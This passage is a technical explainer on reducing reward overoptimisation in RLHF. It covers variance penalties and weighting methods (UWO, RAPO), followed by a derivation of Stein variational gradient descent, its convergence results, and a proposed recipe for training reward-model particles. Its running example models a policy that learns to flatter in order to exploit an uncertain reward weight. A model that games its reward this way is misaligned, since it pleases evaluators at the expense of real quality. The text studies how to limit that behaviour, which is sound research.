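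The penalty has little effect on quality, whose weight has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so the same formula allows about 200 units of quality. A developer would want this behaviour, but it depends on the particles having the right spread. If they had half the true standard deviation, the policy would produce four times as much flattery.

If we use the minimum reward across particles instead, the best amount of flattery is zero whenever some particles give it a negative weight and others a positive one. With ten independent draws from the posterior, this happens about 99% of the time. Subtracting $k$ standard deviations instead of a multiple of the variance gives $(0.3 - 0.9k)f$ for positive $f$, which is linear, so the policy should produce either no flattery or as much as possible. The variance penalty gives a finite optimum because it grows with $f^2$, while the expected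 gain grows only in proportion to $f$.

Real training also includes the KL penalty. Suppose that flattery in the reference model's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimal policy then has an average flattery of

$$\frac{0.3}{\beta + 2\lambda\sigma^2}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, this is 3 units without the variance penalty, 0.33 with $\lambda = 0.5$, and 0.04 with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta) = 5$. When $\lambda$ is tied to $\beta$ in this way, loosening the KL penalty eventually reduces the policy's flattery, because the adversary gains more freedom than the policy does.

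### A detour in a gridworld

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) includes a small experiment in which a penalty changes what an agent does. The paper's method infers a posterior over rewards from an expert's demonstrations instead of from comparisons. In the experiment, the agent moves around a grid towards a goal in the top right corner. The reward of every tile is known almost exactly, except for the one in the middle of the right-hand side, whose prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The only demonstration would make sense whether or not that tile is worth crossing.

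From the bottom right corner, the agent can go up through the unknown tile or left around it. Under the posterior mean reward, the expected return is 8.0 for going up and 5.2 for going left, so the agent takes the shorter route up. When Bajgar and colleagues subtracted two standard deviations from the reward, the value of going up dropped to 2.7 and the agent went around. By interpolation, a penalty of slightly more than one standard deviation would have been enough to change its route.

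They also compared two policies on 100 random 8×8 grids. One maximised the average return over the posterior, and the other, more cautious policy maximised the average over the worst 10% of reward functions. With samples from the exact posterior, caution raised the worst-10% average from 59.9 to 62.1, a difference within the margin of error. The cautious policy's return under the true reward was 75.8, compared with 75.4 for the other policy. With the approximate posterior, caution raised the worst-10% average only from 49.0 to 49.7 and lowered the true return from 70.8 to 66.9. Caution therefore did worse when the posterior was less accurate, although these differences are small too.

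The truly optimal policy averaged −4.1 over the worst 10%, because it crossed states that the demonstrations never covered. A conservative objective would have rejected it. The excellent Breakout policy in the last section had a similar problem.

### Disagreement about responses and about policies

The rules above treat each response separately, but a developer cares about the policy's average reward. Let $d(y) = \pi(y \mid x) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the change in each response's probability. The change in average reward is $\sum_y d(y)\,r(x,y)$, and its variance across the posterior is

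$$\sum_{y}\sum_{y'} d(y)\,d(y')\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[r(x,y),\, r(x,y')\big] = d^\top \Sigma\, d$$

where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of covariances between responses. Suppose that a policy returns one more unit of flattery than the reference half the time and one less the other half. Each response has a variance of 0.81, so UWO with $\lambda = 0.5$ subtracts 0.4 from both. Yet every particle gives this policy the same average reward as the reference response, because the flattery cancels out. The penalty is for a risk that doesn't exist.

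Particles make the correct calculation simple. For each particle, we compute the policy's average reward minus the reference model's, and then we take the variance of these differences. This variance includes every covariance, and the arbitrary offsets cancel because the changes in probability sum to zero.

In practice, the scores for two responses can have a very large covariance. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten scoring layers on top of one frozen 2-billion-parameter model. On a benchmark's reasoning questions, the variance of the ten scores for the preferred response averaged 4.71, but the variance of its lead over the rejected response averaged only 0.09. If rejected responses vary about as much, the two scores have a correlation of around 0.99. On chat questions the averages were 4.22 and 2.37, so the scoring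 layers disagreed much more about which response was better. Yet a penalty on the raw variance would have been about as large for reasoning as for chat. Because these scoring layers share features, they probably agree more than separately trained networks would.

One way to use this structure is to let the adversary choose a single reward function for the whole policy, instead of a different one for each response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) does this for rewards that are linear in a network's final features. The adversary picks weights from an ellipsoid around the estimated weights to minimise the policy's reward relative to a set of reference responses. The paper proves that this is less conservative than penalising each response separately.

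Banerjee and colleagues ask a different question: which small update is least likely to leave the policy worse than the reference model? They assume that the learned rewards $R$ equal the true rewards $r^*$ plus normal errors with covariance $\Sigma$. The update maximises $R^\top d$ subject to a limit on $d^\top H d$, where the matrix $H$ determines which changes count as large. Ordinary gradient steps use the identity matrix for $H$, and a KL limit is approximately a diagonal matrix with entries $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $v$ is the direction the update would take given the true rewards, the probability of making the policy worse is

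$$\text{risk} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{v^\top r^*}{\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction is the true gain divided by the standard deviation of the estimated gain. It is largest when $H = \Sigma$, which gives an update proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(R - c)$, with $c$ a baseline for each prompt. Subtracting $\lambda\, d^\top\Sigma\, d$ from the objective leads to the same direction. The flattery step of $0.3/\sigma^2$ has this form as well, a mean divided by a variance.

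If the errors are independent across responses, the update simply divides each reward's lead over the baseline by its variance:

$$S(x,y) = \frac{R(x,y) - c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)}$$

Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO) divides the reward by its variance and uses the result as the reward in PPO. A response with an uncertain reward therefore has less influence on training, whether its score is high or low. UWO instead subtracts the variance, which lowers the response's reward.

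In simulations with 50 to 1,000 possible responses, the covariance-weighted update made the policy worse in 5% to 7% of trials. The figure was 16% to 19% for the unweighted update, 17% to 20% for UWO with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 20% to 33% for UWO with $\lambda = 1$. The set-up disadvantaged UWO because its penalty could easily outweigh the reward. With 100 responses, the typical true reward was about 0.1, while the error variances ranged from 0.1 to 5. Weighting also had no advantage when every response had the same variance.

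For the language-model experiments, Banerjee and colleagues trained 20 scoring layers on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run used one layer's score as the reward and the other 19 to estimate its variance. A separate human-preference model served as the gold reward. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the policy ended up no better than the reference.

| Policy and objective | KL up to 0.5 | KL up to 2 | KL up to 8 |
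|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, ordinary PPO | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, UWO ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary PPO | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UWO ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

The Qwen result doesn't test the theorem, which covers only updates so small that no response's probability reaches zero. For whole sequences of text, the limit on update size is too small for a computer to represent. RAPO also ignores the covariances between responses, and its variances come from uncentred scores, so they include the arbitrary offsets. The scoring layers were weak, with an average accuracy of 58.6% on held-out pairs, and the paper gives conflicting counts of the Qwen runs behind each figure (20 in one place and 60 to 69 in another). These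 runs used only one setting for UWO, so a stronger penalty might have done better. The experiment does suggest that using the variance as a weight can help where a small subtraction makes almost no difference.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) gives a simpler treatment that assumes independent errors from the start. In its three-response example, a poor response has a high but very uncertain estimated reward. Ignoring the variance makes the policy worse than the reference 39% of the time, and using it cuts this to 0.15%. In an experiment with 80 GPT-2 policies per method, using the variance cut the share that did worse than the reference from 29% to 5%, but did not significantly change the average true reward. The paper gives the optimal policy as $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(R/\beta\sigma^2)$ up to a constant, but this leaves out the baseline. Without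 it, adding 10 points to every reward would favour the responses with the smallest variance.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) similarly gives uncertain rewards less weight in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which standardises the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. In GRPO, one spuriously high reward gives its response a large advantage and pushes good responses below the group average. The method estimates uncertainty without an ensemble.

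### How many particles does a variance need?

All of these methods need an estimate of the variance, and a few particles give a poor one. For n independent draws from a normal distribution, the relative standard error of the sample variance is $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$. Hahami and colleagues point out that this is 71% for five draws. It falls to 47% for ten draws and 32% for twenty, and reaching 10% takes about 200.

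In the flattery example, the variance estimated from five draws would be between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true variance in 95% of cases. Even if the mean were known exactly, the recommended amount of flattery could be anywhere from 0.13 to 3.1 units, when the correct amount is 0.37. The errors are lopsided because dividing by a variance estimate that is too small can make the recommended amount very large. With five draws, the average recommended amount is twice the correct one, and with three it is infinite.

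This probably explains a result from Banerjee and colleagues' simulations. With the exact variances, the weighted update made the policy worse in 0.8% of trials, compared with 3.4% for the unweighted one. Estimating the variances from ten reward models raised the risk to 1.3%, and from five to 2.3%. With three it was 5.2%, higher than with no weighting. In the Qwen experiments, going from 20 reward models to five raised RAPO's risk from 5–7% to 14–22%. Ordinary PPO also did worse in the smaller set-up, although it doesn't use the variance, so something other than the variance estimate must have changed.

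The same particles score every response, so training on more responses does not average out errors in the uncertainty estimates. If five particles happen to score flattery similarly, the estimated uncertainty will be too low for every flattering response the policy produces.

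## How does Stein variational gradient descent produce a posterior?

The variance calculations at the end of the last section assumed that the particles were independent draws from the posterior, which are hard to get for a large network. Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, proposed starting from an arbitrary set of particles and moving them jointly in small steps until the set resembles the posterior. Because the particles push each other apart, they can cover the posterior more evenly than independent draws would.

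### How a small shift changes the distribution

Let $p_D(\theta)$ stand for the posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$ and $q$ for the current distribution of the particles. For now, treat $q$ as a smooth density, as if there were infinitely many particles. The aim is to reduce the KL divergence from $q$ to $p_D$. One step moves every particle by a small amount:

$$\theta' = \theta + \epsilon\,\phi(\theta)$$

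Here $\phi$ gives a direction and speed at every point, and $\epsilon$ is the step size. Where the shift stretches a region, the same probability covers more volume, so the density at the new point is $q(\theta)/\det(I+\epsilon\nabla\phi(\theta))$. The KL divergence after the step is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_\epsilon \,\|\, p_D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log q(\theta) - \log\det(I+\epsilon\nabla\phi(\theta)) - \log p_D(\theta+\epsilon\phi(\theta))\big]$$

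For small $\epsilon$, the log-determinant is approximately $\epsilon\,\nabla\!\cdot\phi$, where the divergence $\nabla\!\cdot\phi$ is the sum of the derivatives $\partial\phi_i/\partial\theta_i$. The log-posterior changes by about $\epsilon\,\phi\cdot\nabla\log p_D$. This gives

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}(q_\epsilon \,\|\, p_D)\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\phi(\theta)\cdot\nabla\log p_D(\theta) + \nabla\!\cdot\phi(\theta)\big]$$

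The first term is the average gain in log-posterior, and the second is the rate at which the shift spreads the particles out. A step can lower the KL divergence in either way.

If $q$ already equals the posterior, no shift should help. Stein's identity confirms this:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p_D}\big[\phi\cdot\nabla\log p_D + \nabla\!\cdot\phi\big] = \int \nabla\!\cdot(p_D\,\phi)\,d\theta = 0$$

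The integral is zero if $p_D\phi$ vanishes far from the origin. For a standard normal target, $\nabla\log p_D = -\theta$, and the shift $\phi(\theta)=\theta$ moves every particle away from zero, so the expectation is $\mathbb{E}_q[1-\theta^2]$. This is zero if the particles have mean square 1. If their mean square is 0.5, the expectation is 0.5 and spreading out lowers the KL divergence. If the mean square is 2, the expectation is −1 and the particles should contract.

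### The best shift in a kernel's function space

Without further restrictions, the steepest direction is $\nabla\log p_D - \nabla\log q$. We can't compute this from a finite set of particles, because such a set has no density $q$ to differentiate. Liu and Wang avoid the problem by considering only smooth shifts built from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two parameter settings are. They use the Gaussian kernel

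$$k(\theta,\theta') = e^{-\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^2/h}$$

which is 1 for identical settings and falls to 0.37 at a distance of $\sqrt h$. The number $h$ is the bandwidth.

Each component of $\phi$ must be a weighted sum of kernel bumps, $\sum_m c_m k(\theta_m,\cdot)$, or a limit of such sums. These functions form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space $\mathcal H$, whose norm is large for functions that change abruptly. In this space, the inner product of a function with $k(\theta,\cdot)$ returns the function's value at $\theta$, and the inner product with a derivative of $k(\theta,\cdot)$ returns the corresponding derivative. Using both facts, we can write the rate of KL reduction as one inner product:

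$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\phi\cdot\nabla\log p_D + \nabla\!\cdot\phi\big] = \langle \phi, \phi^*\rangle_{\mathcal H}, \qquad \phi^*(\cdot) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[k(\theta,\cdot)\nabla\log p_D(\theta) + \nabla_\theta k(\theta,\cdot)\big]$$

Among shifts of a given norm, the one that points along $\phi^*$ makes this inner product largest, so $\phi^*$ is the best direction. The density $q$ now appears only inside an expectation, and an average over the $n$ particles can replace it:

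$$\phi(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[k(\theta_j,\theta)\,\nabla\log p_D(\theta_j) + \nabla_{\theta_j}k(\theta_j,\theta)\big]$$

At each iteration, the algorithm evaluates $\phi$ at every particle and then moves each $\theta_i$ by $\epsilon\,\phi(\theta_i)$.

The norm of $\phi^*$ is the kernelised Stein discrepancy (KSD), the fastest rate at which any shift of norm 1 could still reduce the KL divergence. With $s = \nabla\log p_D$, it has a closed form:

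$$\mathrm{KSD}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'\sim q}\big[s(\theta)\cdot s(\theta')\,k + s(\theta)\cdot\nabla_{\theta'}k + s(\theta')\cdot\nabla_{\theta}k + \nabla_\theta\!\cdot\nabla_{\theta'}k\big]$$

For the Gaussian kernel and many others, the kernelised Stein discrepancy is zero only when $q$ equals the posterior. A developer can compute it from the particles and the gradients of the log posterior at those particles. This is useful because SVGD has no training loss to monitor. Liu (2017) pointed out in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent as Gradient Flow* that the update is not the gradient of any function of the particles' positions.

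### Attraction and repulsion

The first term in the update is attraction. Each particle follows a weighted average of all the particles' gradients, in which nearby particles count most. The second term is repulsion. For the Gaussian kernel, particle $\theta_j$ contributes

$$\nabla_{\theta_j}k(\theta_j,\theta) = \frac{2}{h}(\theta-\theta_j)\,k(\theta_j,\theta)$$

which points away from $\theta_j$. The push is strongest at a distance of $\sqrt{h/2}$ and fades beyond it. It is also zero at zero distance, so two particles that start in exactly the same place receive the same update at every step and never separate.

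The posterior enters the algorithm only through $\nabla\log p_D$. For a reward model, this is the gradient derived earlier, in which the normalising constant $p(D)$ disappears. Computing it exactly requires a pass through all $N$ comparisons, so Liu and Wang estimate it from a random minibatch $\Omega$ of size $B$:

$$\nabla\log p_D(\theta) \approx \nabla\log p(\theta) + \frac{N}{B}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\nabla\log\sigma(\Delta_i(\theta))$$

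The factor $N/B$ matters more here than in ordinary training, where a larger learning rate can make up for a smaller gradient. Leaving it out would weaken the data's influence relative to the prior and the repulsion, much as averaging the loss would, and the particles would approximate the wrong posterior.

Each iteration needs $n$ gradients, which can run in parallel, and $n^2$ kernel values. Liu and Wang expected a few hundred particles to be enough in practice, in which case the gradients account for most of the computation.

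The median rule sets the kernel bandwidth to $h = \mathrm{med}^2/\ln n$, where med is the median distance between pairs of particles at the current iteration. At that distance the kernel equals $1/n$, so the other particles together have about as much influence on a particle as its own gradient does. With ten particles, a typical neighbour has a weight of 0.1. The rule is a heuristic, and the derivation does not show that it gives the right spread.

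### One particle, or a very narrow kernel

With one particle, the kernel is 1 and its gradient is 0, so the update is $\phi(\theta)=\nabla\log p_D(\theta)$. This is gradient ascent towards the most probable parameters, known as maximum a posteriori (MAP) training. For a reward model, MAP training minimises the total Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty from the prior. Liu and Wang considered SVGD's reduction to MAP training an advantage over Monte Carlo methods, since MAP training often works well and SVGD with few particles stays close to it.

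If there are several particles and the bandwidth shrinks towards zero, the kernel between any two separate particles vanishes, and so does the repulsion. Each particle keeps only its own gradient:

$$\phi(\theta_i) \to \frac1n\nabla\log p_D(\theta_i)$$

Apart from the factor $1/n$, which the step size can absorb, this is $n$ separate MAP training runs. In effect it is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained independently from different random starts.

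The members of a deep ensemble can disagree only if they reach different solutions. In the quality and flattery example, the log-posterior has a single peak, so every member would converge to the same weights, including the same weight on flattery, and a penalty on disagreement would be zero for every response. SVGD with a reasonable bandwidth would keep the particles apart. A neural network's log-posterior has many peaks, so the members of a deep ensemble usually differ, but how much they differ need not match the width of the posterior.

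The result depends on the order in which the limits are taken. Carrillo, Skrzeczkowski and Warnett (2026), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent dynamics for highly concentrated kernels*, start with infinitely many particles and then shrink the bandwidth, making the kernel taller as it narrows. However narrow the kernel gets, each particle still has neighbours within its range, so the particles continue to repel each other. In the limit, they follow the unrestricted steepest direction, $\nabla\log p_D-\nabla\log q$, at a speed proportional to their local density. What happens when the bandwidth shrinks as particles are added is still an open problem in general.

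### Two particles on a normal distribution

The smallest case that has repulsion can be solved by hand. Let the target be a standard normal distribution and put two particles at $a$ and $-a$. The kernel between them is $\kappa=e^{-4a^2/h}$. The particle at $a$ receives $-a$ from its own gradient, $\kappa a$ from the other particle's gradient and $(4a/h)\kappa$ from repulsion, so

$$\phi(a) = \frac{a}{2}\Big[-1+\Big(1+\frac4h\Big)e^{-4a^2/h}\Big]$$

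Small values of $a$ make this positive and large ones make it negative, so the particles settle where the bracket is zero:

$$a^2 = \frac h4\ln\Big(1+\frac4h\Big)$$

The mean of the two particles is exactly right. Their variance, computed with divisor $n$, is $a^2$, which is below the true value of 1 at every finite bandwidth because $\ln(1+u)<u$ for positive $u$. Near the resting point, the remaining error shrinks exponentially at the rate in the last column, with time measured as the sum of the step sizes.

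| Bandwidth $h$ | Resting position $a$ | Variance $a^2$ | Rate of approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

A narrow kernel gives almost no spread, as in the deep-ensemble limit for a posterior with a single peak, while a wide kernel gives nearly the right variance but takes longer to reach it. Under the median rule, $h=4a^2/\ln 2$, and combining this with the formula for $a^2$ gives $h=4$ and a variance of 0.69.

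The last section used the usual sample variance, which divides by $n-1$. That correction is right for independent draws, but SVGD particles are not independent. Here it gives 1.39, which overestimates the variance by 39%, while dividing by $n$ underestimates it by 31%. For the flattery weight, whose posterior has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.9, two particles would settle at about −0.45 and 1.05. With $\lambda=0.5$, the policy should produce 0.37 units of flattery, but the particles' variance leads to 0.53 units with divisor $n$ and 0.27 with divisor $n-1$. A developer should therefore choose the divisor along with $\lambda$.

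The KSD doesn't show that the particles are too close together. At $h=4$, its square is 0.028 for the SVGD particles and 0.106 for two particles at ±1, which have the correct variance. For two independent draws it averages 0.75. By this measure SVGD does much better than random sampling, but the KSD depends on the whole shape of the distribution, so it can be lower for a pair whose variance is wrong. The KSD is still above zero when the particles stop moving, because $\phi$ is zero at the two particles but not everywhere else.

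A different kernel removes the error in this example. With $k(\theta,\theta')=1+\theta\theta'$, the update at $a$ is $a-a^3$, so the particles settle at exactly ±1. More generally, Liu and Wang proved in 2018 that SVGD with a linear kernel recovers the mean and variance of a normal distribution exactly if there are more particles than dimensions. *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (Korba, Arbel and colleagues, 2020) describes this result. A reward model has far more parameters than any practical number of particles, and its posterior isn't normal. A later section covers what happens to the spread in high dimensions.

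### The first experiments

Liu and Wang first tested SVGD on a mixture of two normal distributions centred at −2 and 2, with twice as much probability on the second. They started 100 particles around −10, where the target has almost no probability. The particles crossed the nearer peak and covered both. SVGD estimated the averages of several simple functions about as accurately as the same number of independent draws from the target, or more accurately.

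On eight small logistic regression datasets, SVGD gave nearly the same results as a well-established MCMC method. A second experiment used small neural networks, with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units, on ten regression datasets. SVGD with 20 particles had a lower average test error than probabilistic backpropagation, a method designed for Bayesian neural networks, on nine of the ten datasets, though several of the differences were within the margin of error. On the largest dataset, SVGD took 684 seconds and probabilistic backpropagation took 7,777.

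These results showed that SVGD was practical. But the experiments measured how well the networks predicted test data, not whether 20 particles had the same spread as the posterior, and they didn't compare SVGD with a deep ensemble.

### Convergence with infinitely many particles

Liu and Wang left the error rate of SVGD as an open question. The first answers treated the particles as a smooth density $q_t$ that changes over time $t$. As the step size goes to zero, Liu showed that

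$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_D) = -\,\mathrm{KSD}(q_t, p_D)^2$$

The KL divergence therefore never rises, and it keeps falling until the KSD is zero. Korba and colleagues used this to derive a convergence rate for finite steps. The KL divergence can't drop below zero, so its total decrease is at most its initial value. After $T$ iterations, the average squared KSD is therefore at most a constant times $\mathrm{KL}(q_0\,\|\,p_D)/T$. Their proof assumes that the kernel, its derivatives and the curvature of the log-posterior are bounded, and that the KSD stays bounded during training.

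A bound on the average KSD over a run gives little information about the final particles, which are the ones a developer would use. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantitative Local Convergence of Mean-Field Stein Variational Gradient Flow* that such a bound still allows the KSD to stay small for a long time and then rise considerably. Averaging over the run would avoid this, but for reward models it would mean storing many checkpoints of every particle and scoring responses with all of them.

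Chizat and colleagues prove convergence rates for the final distribution, for a family of kernels on a periodic domain and for particles that start close to the target. The rates are better for kernels with a sharp point at zero distance than for Gaussian-like kernels, which converge very slowly by their measure because they smooth out the fine differences between $q$ and the target that the update must correct. The guarantee also gets exponentially worse as the dimension grows, unless the target becomes smoother too.

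Carrillo, Skrzeczkowski and Warnett (2024) proved in *The Stein-log-Sobolev inequality and the exponential rate of convergence* that unusual kernels can speed up convergence, making the KL divergence fall exponentially. The proof depends on an inequality that bounds the KL divergence by a multiple of the squared KSD. Korba and colleagues explain that this inequality fails for many common targets when the kernel is as smooth as the Gaussian. The kernels that satisfy it in the 2024 paper have weights that grow roughly like the inverse of the posterior density, and in more than one dimension they become infinite at zero distance. Such kernels would be hard to implement for a posterior whose log-density varies by thousands of nats.

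A kernel that is infinite at zero distance also makes each particle's interaction with itself infinite. Teolis and de Hoop (2026) leave out this self-interaction in *Riesz-Kernel Stein Variational Gradient Descent*. They prove that, on a periodic domain, the time-averaged particles still converge as the number of particles and the running time both grow.

### Convergence with a finite number of particles

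Liu observed that with a fixed number $n$ of particles, longer training can't make the approximation arbitrarily accurate. A useful theorem therefore has to show how the error depends on $n$.

Shi and Mackey (2022), in *A Finite-Particle Convergence Rate for Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, proved the first rate for finite $n$, for targets with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. They showed that $n$ particles stay close to the infinite-particle flow and that this flow approaches the target. This approach is difficult because small differences between the particles and the flow can grow extremely fast, as an exponential of an exponential. Their bound on the KSD shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log\log n}$, which falls by only 44% when $n$ increases from ten to a million. They suspected that the true rate was better.

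Banerjee, Balasubramanian and Ghosal (2024), in *Improved Finite-Particle Convergence Rates for Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, avoided the comparison with the infinite-particle flow. They start the particles at random and follow the joint distribution of all $n$ positions. Its KL divergence from $n$ independent copies of the posterior changes at a rate with two parts: a decrease of $n$ times the expected squared KSD, and a much smaller increase that comes from each particle's interaction with itself. Adding up the changes over a running time $T$ gives

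$$\text{average of } \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KSD}^2] \;\le\; \frac{C_0}{T} + \frac{C_1}{n}$$

where $C_0$ is the initial KL divergence per particle and $C_1$ depends on the kernel and on the curvature of the log-posterior. After a long enough run, the KSD is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Going from ten particles to a million now reduces the bound by a factor of 316.

This is the same rate as for independent draws. For two particles, a standard normal target and $h=4$, $C_1/n$ is 0.75, which equals the average squared KSD of two independent draws. The particles in the worked example did far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

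Under mild conditions, the bound on the KSD grows in proportion to the number of parameters $d$, as $d/\sqrt n$. For a reward model with a million parameters and ten particles, the bound gives no useful information. The Wasserstein distance, a stronger measure of error, is how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem's bound on this distance shrinks only as about $n^{-1/(36d)}$ when $d$ is large. Independent draws also get much worse by this measure in high dimensions, so the problem isn't specific to SVGD.

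Some of the assumptions also fail. The bound above is for infinitely small steps. The version for finite steps needs at least $n^2$ iterations, and that number grows without limit as the posterior's tails approach those of a normal distribution. This version excludes normal tails, so it doesn't cover even the quality and flattery example, whose prior is normal. Both it and Korba and colleagues' result also require the log-posterior to have bounded curvature, which generally isn't true for a network with several layers because it multiplies its weights together.

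Balasubramanian, Banerjee and Korba (2026), in *Uniform-in-time Propagation-of-Chaos for Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, study how closely $n$ particles track the infinite-particle flow. For general targets and smooth, bounded kernels, they bound the difference between the time averages of the two. The bound holds for any running time but shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\log\log n}$. For a normal target and the kernel $1+\theta\cdot\theta'$, the errors in the mean and covariance are of order $1/\sqrt n$ at every moment, without time averaging. They extend this result to some targets with several peaks by transforming the parameters so that the target becomes normal. The kernel must then include the transformation, which is unknown for a reward model's posterior.

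Changing the algorithm can give stronger guarantees. *Regularized Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (He, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) points out that kernel smoothing makes SVGD differ from the steepest descent of the KL divergence, and proposes a method that can be adjusted to lie anywhere between the two. *Finite-Particle Rates for Regularized Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2026) gives error rates for that method with finitely many particles.

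Another option is to add random noise to every step, as some MCMC methods do. *Quantitative Target Convergence and Uniform-in-Time Propagation of Chaos for Langevin-Regularized SVGD* (2026) proves that the final particles then approach the target exponentially fast, up to an error that shrinks as a power of $n$. The target must satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, which holds for the quality and flattery posterior because its log-density curves downwards at least as steeply as a normal distribution's. For a deep reward model, whose posterior has many separate peaks, the inequality may fail or hold only with a constant so poor that convergence would be impractically slow.

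## How would SVGD be run on reward models, and has anyone done it?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses SVGD to spread out a set of reward models and then trains a language model against them. The procedure in this section is therefore a proposal that combines existing parts. Researchers have separately run SVGD on image classifiers, on adapters for a 7-billion-parameter language model, and on policies and robot controllers.

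### The procedure

1. Choose what a particle is. It can be a whole reward model, a LoRA adapter with its own scoring layer, or only the scoring layer.

2. Create n particles with different starting points. For scoring layers, draw the weights from the prior. Whole networks all start from the same pretrained weights, so each needs some random noise, because SVGD never separates identical particles. The standard LoRA initialisation sets one of the adapter's two factors to zero, which makes all the adapters compute the same function at first. It is safer to draw both factors at random.

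3. Take a minibatch $\Omega$ of $B$ comparisons and compute the log-posterior gradient of each particle $j$:
$$g_j = \nabla\log p(\theta_j) + \frac NB\sum_{i\in\Omega}\sigma(-\Delta_i(\theta_j))\,\big[\nabla r_{\theta_j}(x_i,y_i^+)-\nabla r_{\theta_j}(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

4. Compute the kernel $k(\theta_j,\theta_l)$ for every pair of particles, with the bandwidth from the median rule.

5. Move every particle by $\epsilon\,\phi(\theta_j)$, using the SVGD update from the last section with the $g_j$ as gradients. In practice, an optimiser such as Adam would set the step size for each parameter. Turn off its weight decay, because $g_j$ already includes the prior.

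6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until two things stop changing: each particle's loss on held-out comparisons, and the particles' disagreement on a fixed set of unfamiliar responses. The loss alone isn't enough, because the spread can take much longer to settle.

7. Freeze the particles. Score each response from the policy with every particle, and subtract that particle's score for a reference response to the same prompt.

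8. Combine the centred scores with a conservative rule, such as $\hat\mu-\lambda\hat\sigma^2$, and train the policy on the result with a KL penalty.

9. When the policy's responses have changed a lot, collect comparisons on some of them and return to step 3.

Even a perfect approximation of the posterior can be a poor reward model if the prior is poor. For example, *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) fits a small neural network to pairwise comparisons of a one-dimensional function, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an accurate but compute-intensive form of MCMC. After 100 comparisons, the posterior over the weights was almost identical to the prior and the fit was bad. After 2,000, the fit was much better. A pretrained backbone should reduce this problem, but a developer should still check that the particles' average predicts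 held-out comparisons about as well as an ordinary reward model.

### Memory and compute

The choice in step 1 largely determines how much compute and memory SVGD needs. A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ on an $m \times n'$ weight matrix has $r(m+n')$ parameters. For a backbone with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, rank-16 adapters on the query and value matrices of every layer add up to 8.4 million parameters per particle, while a scoring layer has 4,096.

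The table assumes 16 bytes for each trainable parameter (the weight, its gradient and Adam's running averages) and 2 bytes for each frozen one. It leaves out activation memory, which depends on the batch.

| Particle | Memory, 5 particles | Memory, 20 particles | Training compute, 5 and 20 particles | Backbone passes to score a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 560 GB | 2,240 GB | 5 and 20 times one reward model | 5 and 20 |
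| LoRA adapter | 14.7 GB | 16.7 GB | about 3 and 13 times | 5 and 20 |
| Scoring layer | 14 GB | 14 GB | under one | 1 |

Adapters save far more memory than compute. As *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) points out, SVGD over adapters still needs a forward and a backward pass for every particle. Together, the two passes take about two-thirds as much compute as in full training, because the frozen weights need no gradients. With SVGD over scoring layers alone, the backbone can process 80,000 comparisons once for all particles. The stored features take up about 1.3 GB, and training on them takes almost no compute.

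SVGD also has to train its particles together, because it needs every particle's current gradient before it can move any of them. A deep ensemble can train its members one after another on the same hardware, so five whole networks never need more than 112 GB at a time.

Doan, Shamsi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Learning (Bella)*, measured the memory savings on an image model with 113 million trainable parameters. With five particles, SVGD used 8.4 GB over whole networks and 4.5 GB over adapters. With 20 particles, it used 26.1 GB and 4.6 GB. With five particles, adapters were slightly more accurate than whole networks on the image benchmark CIFAR-100 (87.6% against 87.0%) and slightly less accurate on ImageNet (78.2% against 79.4%). On DomainNet, which tests classifiers on unfamiliar styles of image, adapters reached 81.4%, whole networks 83.7% and a single network 69.8%.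 The margins of error for adapters and whole networks overlap.

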